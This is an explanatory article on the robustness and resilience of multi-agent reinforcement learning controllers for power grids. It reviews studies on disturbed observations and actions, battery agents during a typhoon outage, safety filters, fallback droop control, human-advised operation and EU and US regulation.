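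Here $u$ is the disturbance, $s_0$ a normal starting state and $s_u$ the state at time $t_u$, when the disturbance ends. The disturbance acts throughout the episode in the first formula but only determines the starting state in the second.

In the earlier example of droop control on the two-bus feeder, bus 2 settled at 1.049 p.u., just within the limit. If the meter at bus 2 sticks at 1.00, inverter 2 absorbs nothing, inverter 1 absorbs about 0.17, and bus 2 settles at 1.067, above the limit. The pair of inverters is therefore not robust to this fault, but it is resilient, because the voltage returns to 1.049 once someone repairs the meter.

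In one of the study's tests, two small drones coped with extra obstacles on the way to their goal. But when they started from an unfamiliar position close to the goal, they accelerated too fast, overshot and struggled to settle. A grid controller trained only on days with a normal start could have similar trouble after a blackout.

### Thirteen disturbances

| What changes | Disturbances | Who is affected |
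|---|---|---|
| Observations | random noise, errors calculated to mislead an agent at that moment, errors chosen by a trained adversary | all agents slightly, or one agent more strongly |
| Actions | random actions, the worst-looking actions, actions chosen by a trained adversary | all agents slightly, or one agent more strongly |
| Environment | different physical conditions or task settings | all agents |

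The first two rows contain six disturbances each and the third contains one. Li and colleagues tested every team against each of the thirteen disturbances twice, once for robustness and once for resilience, and also tested it once without any disturbance, which makes 27 settings. With 18 tasks, 34 training configurations per task and five training runs per configuration, this came to 82,620 experiments. Three of the tasks are voltage control, one on each of the benchmark's three networks. The others involve traffic, drones and robot hands.

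The study describes all its environments as "real-world", but the voltage agents act in a simulator that uses real consumption and solar data. The environmental disturbances they face include solar output and demand between 70% and 130% of normal, and control actions with 40% to 120% of their usual effect.

Some disturbances also change the voltage limits. The listed upper limit ranges from 0.705 to 1.305 p.u., and at 0.705 a normal voltage of 1 p.u. would count as too high. The study reports the worst result from 50 sampled environments, so a low score could reflect an impossible voltage limit rather than a poor response to the weather.

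### Does robustness carry over?

Teams that performed better in normal conditions tended to be more robust and resilient under mild disturbances. This link weakened as the disturbances became more severe, so performance in normal conditions does little to predict how well a team will handle severe ones.

Robustness to one type of disturbance was also a poor predictor of robustness to another. A team that coped with wrong actions could still fail when its observations were wrong, and a team that coped with small errors in every agent could still fail when one agent had a large error. An operator who has tested a little noise on every meter therefore still has to test a large error in a single meter.

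Li and colleagues conclude that robustness does not generalise across these categories. Their statistics support the slightly weaker claim that results correlate much less between categories than within them. Two earlier training methods they cite fit this pattern. One prepared agents for wrong actions but left them vulnerable to false observations. The other prepared all agents for small disturbances but failed when one agent suffered a large one.

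MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions, probably because it adds noise to the agents' actions throughout training. MAPPO and its variant HAPPO coped better with disturbed observations. Li and colleagues attribute this to the two algorithms' central critic, but MADDPG has one too, so the critic alone cannot explain the difference.

### Which training choices matter

In 9 of the 18 tasks, training settings had a larger effect than the choice of algorithm. Li and colleagues first changed one setting at a time and then analysed the best combination of settings for each task, and the two analyses sometimes gave different results.

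| Choice | On its own | In combination |
|---|---|---|
| Let the critic learn faster than the actor | helps | helps |
| Keep the best version saved during training, not the last | helps | helps |
| Switch off PopArt, which rescales the critic's targets | helps | helps |
| Use Leaky ReLU, which lets artificial neurons pass on weak negative signals | helps | slightly harmful |
| Switch off GAE, a way of smoothing estimates of how good an action was | helps | harmful |
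| Share one network among all agents | harmful on average | helps similar agents |

Keeping the best saved version improved robustness by an average of 13.62%, but resilience and performance without disturbances by less than 3% each. Part of this gain is a selection effect, because the method picks the version with the highest combined score for these three properties. The method also requires engineers to know in advance which disturbances to test.

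For voltage control, the study advises against having agents share one neural network, because inverters in different places need different strategies. The agents in the original benchmark shared one, so separate networks might have improved their results.

A lower discount factor also worked well in combination with other settings on tasks with short episodes, including voltage control. At a factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps (half an hour) away counts for 35% of its value, compared with 90% at 0.99. The lower factor suits inverters because the reactive power they supply now has little effect on voltage hours later.

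All of these comparisons are between learned agents. The study does not show whether droop control would have withstood the same disturbances better.

### Batteries that fail during a storm

*Multiagent Reinforcement Learning in Enhancing Resilience of Microgrids under Extreme Weather Events* (Wu, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a typhoon that cuts a 33-bus microgrid off from the main grid for three to four hours. Five agents trained with MADDPG each control a battery, and fixed rules control five diesel generators and disconnect customers when supply runs short. The agents know when an outage is most likely and can charge the batteries beforehand.

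The table shows results for 16 test days. *Load shedding* is demand that the microgrid leaves unserved.

| Controller | Average daily cost | Highest daily cost | Average load shedding per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule that keeps batteries about half full | $41.51 | $46.42 | almost none |
| Conventional optimiser | $35.06 | $45.08 | 4.12 MW |
| MAPPO | $35.64 | $51.07 | 0.96 MW |
| Five agents, all working | $35.18 | $42.17 | 1.72 MW |
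| One of the five failed | $37.16 | $42.63 | 1.57 MW |
| Three of the five failed | $37.95 | $42.81 | 1.55 MW |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the team is robust to partial failure, since losing three agents raised the average cost by only 8%. But load shedding fell slightly when agents failed, which is odd if the batteries were important during the outage. The generators can supply 6 MW, nearly two-thirds of the maximum load of 9.43 MW, and they don't depend on the agents. The test may show mainly that the microgrid can manage without most of its batteries. The paper also does not specify what a failed agent does, which matters because a battery that stops is much less dangerous than one that charges during a shortage.

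Wrong forecasts did more harm to customers. When solar output was 15% lower than predicted and demand 15% higher, load shedding rose 61%, from 1.72 to 2.77 MW a day. Wu and colleagues still consider this relatively low.

The ranking also depends on the price of unserved demand. The simulation sets this at $1.50 per megawatt-hour, only three times the cost of diesel generation. A hospital would value its supply far more highly and might well prefer the fixed rule, which cost 18% more than the agents but left almost nobody without power.

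The results may not apply to other types of network. On a meshed 14-bus network, the highest daily cost was $241.90, about 5.7 times as much as on the tree-shaped 33-bus network. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the many paths that power can take through a mesh, which make coordination harder to learn. They give no results for the other controllers on the 14-bus network, so it is unclear how much of the increase comes from the agents and how much from the network. The solar inverter networks are also tree-shaped, so success there is weak evidence that the agents would succeed on a meshed transmission grid.

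### How one agent misleads the others

Agents that learn to rely on each other can do worse than droop control when one of them fails. On the two-bus feeder, inverter 2 can correct the voltage more efficiently, so a trained team might learn that agent 1 acts only when agent 2 reports that it needs help. If inverter 2 breaks down but its controller keeps reporting that it needs no help, agent 1 does nothing and bus 2 stays at 1.075. Under droop control, inverter 1 would have reacted to its own voltage and lowered bus 2 to 1.067, which is still too high but better than no response.

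Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026) argue more generally in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents become more predictable, and so easier to attack, when they trust one another to stay within shared safety limits.

Messages give a faulty or compromised agent more ways to do harm. Without them, it can influence other agents only by changing the state of the grid, and its device's capacity limits that change. A false message has no such limit and can reach several agents at once. In PowerNet, agents pass on what they receive, so the error can also spread to distant generators even if the agents in between work correctly.

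Messages with a fixed meaning are easier to check. If a neighbour reports a frequency far from an agent's own reading, one of the two is probably wrong. Agents cannot make this comparison with PowerNet's learned messages.

An operator who watches only the reward can also underestimate how dangerous false measurements are. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) fed false voltage measurements to a learned controller on a simulated 123-bus network. One kind of falsification lowered the average reward more, but another caused substantially more voltage violations.

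### Limits, filters and fallback rules

The simplest safeguard is a **hard limit** on what an agent can do. Wu and colleagues build one into their battery controllers. The neural network outputs a number $\pi$ between −1 and 1, which the controller converts into a feasible charging power:

$$a = P_{\text{low}} + \tfrac12(\pi+1)\,(P_{\text{up}}-P_{\text{low}}).$$

$P_{\text{up}}$ is the highest charging power the battery can accept without exceeding its maximum charge level or power rating. $P_{\text{low}}$ is the corresponding limit for discharging, written as a negative number. The battery stays within these limits whatever the network outputs. For example, a 6 MWh battery with a maximum charge level of 90% and a maximum power of 2 MW has room for 0.3 MWh when it is at 85%, so it can charge at up to 1.2 MW over the next 15 minutes.

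This guarantee depends on an accurate meter. If the battery is at 85% but the meter shows 60%, the controller lets it charge at the full 2 MW, and it reaches about 93%. The limit also protects only the battery, so five batteries that each stay within their own limits can still together push a bus voltage out of range.

A **safety filter** can cover the whole network by checking the agents' proposed actions against a grid model and making the smallest correction that keeps all voltages within limits:

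$$\min_{\mathbf q}\ \sum_i (q_i-\hat q_i)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad 0.95\le v_i(\mathbf q)\le 1.05,$$

where $\hat q_i$ is the reactive power that agent $i$ proposes. On the feeder, suppose agent 1 proposes to absorb nothing and agent 2 proposes to absorb 0.10. The model predicts 1.065 at bus 2. If both inverters have enough capacity, the filter changes the amounts to 0.06 and 0.22, which brings bus 2 to exactly 1.05.

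The correction depends on the accuracy of the model. If the lines' real reactance is 20% lower than the model assumes, bus 2 ends up at 1.055. A margin helps, for example a target of 1.04 instead of 1.05, but it requires more reactive power. The filter also needs every agent's proposal and current data from the whole network, so it brings back the central computer that decentralised control was meant to avoid. A local filter can work without that computer only by leaving room for whatever the other agents might do.

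An agent that loses its data or behaves implausibly can fall back on a fixed local rule such as droop control. Engineers can analyse this rule in advance and choose a slope that keeps the voltage stable. However, the rule cannot replace lost capacity, as in the feeder with one broken inverter, so a stable voltage may still be too high.

Switching to the fallback can itself cause problems. If one failed data link makes a hundred devices switch in the same second, they may repeat the problem of the German solar inverters that all disconnected at the same frequency. Staggered or gradual switching reduces this risk. If only some devices switch, the remaining agents have to work alongside droop control, so their training should include devices that use it.

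### Training and testing for failure

Training with disturbed measurements, as in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, can prepare an agent for similar disturbances, but without any guarantee. The results of Li and colleagues suggest that the benefits may not extend to other kinds of failure, so a training programme for inverters would have to combine failed devices, wrong readings, lost messages and unusual weather.

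Offline tests can limit the estimated risk. If an agent survives $n$ independent test days without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its probability of failure per day is about

$$p < \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 100 test days without a failure, the risk could still be 3% a day, or about 11 failures a year. An operator who accepts at most one failure in ten years would need about 11,000 test days without one. Even then, the estimate applies only to conditions like those in the tests, and an attacker would look for conditions the tests left out.

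Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, propose ways to measure both properties. They examined a single trained agent that relieves overloaded lines on the 14-substation grid in Grid2Op. They disturbed only the data the agent received, not the grid itself. Their robustness measures include the loss of reward, the number of changed decisions and the time until the grid fails. For resilience, they measure how far performance drops, how long it takes to reach its lowest point and how long it then takes to recover.

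The average results over 35 episodes depended strongly on the type of disturbance:

| Disturbance | Survival compared with normal | Changed decisions per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random faults, 20% chance of a new one per step | about 95% | 6.1 |
| Small calculated errors at every step | above 90% | 1.7 |
| Disturbances timed by a trained adversary | below 30% | 53.4 |

An agent that withstands ordinary measurement faults can still fail against an adversary that has learned when to interfere. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the trained adversary could also replace readings with zero or a very large number, which a plausibility check might catch.

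The resilience measures can be misleading on their own. The trained adversary caused the fewest drops in performance per 1,000 steps, 0.38 compared with 0.62 to 0.88 for the others, even though the grid failed much sooner under it. Tjhay and colleagues let disturbances continue while they measure recovery, whereas Li and colleagues stop them first, so the two studies' resilience scores cannot be compared.

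### Advice before control

In *shadow operation*, an agent receives live data and calculates actions that are never carried out. Engineers can see how it handles real measurements, including missing and wrong ones, without risk to the grid. However, they cannot see how the grid or the other agents would respond. For example, two inverters may each plan a sensible correction to the same high voltage, but engineers will see that the two overcorrect only when both act or when the plans are simulated together.

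The next step is for the agent to advise a person. Tjhay and colleagues describe an arrangement in which a human dispatcher checks the network every five minutes and receives a recommendation, with its predicted effect and the agent's confidence in it. The dispatcher can accept the recommendation, ask for an explanation or look for another solution.

Grid organisations in Texas describe a similar role for AI. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the operator of most of the state's grid, presents machine learning as a way to give operators real-time recommendations so they can decide faster. Texas RE (2026), the regional body responsible for reliability, described AI in a talk as support for human decisions. Such tools help people in a control room, whereas a team of agents would operate equipment by itself. In the studies described so far, learned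 controllers operated only simulated grids.

Human approval suits decisions that can wait a few minutes, such as switching or redispatching on a transmission grid. PowerNet's agents act 20 times a second, which is too fast for a person to approve each action. People can supervise such agents only indirectly, by setting their limits, watching for unusual behaviour and switching them off. Fast control therefore has to rely much more on automatic safeguards.

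### Law and reliability guidance

The European Union's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by sector, including electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

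Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, including safeguards against manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Tjhay and colleagues object that the Act does not specify how to measure robustness and does not address resilience, so they propose their own metrics. They have not yet set pass marks, which they plan to develop with decision-makers. Until pass marks exist, a developer can report that an agent survives 95% as long with faulty data as without it, but not whether that is good enough.

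The North American reliability body NERC has published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations, according to the American Public Power Association. Unlike NERC's reliability standards, a white paper is guidance and is not binding. The American cybersecurity agency CISA has issued principles for using AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment. Wills reports in *CISA’s AI Guidance to Power Plants* that the first two of the four principles are to understand AI and to consider whether and how to use it.
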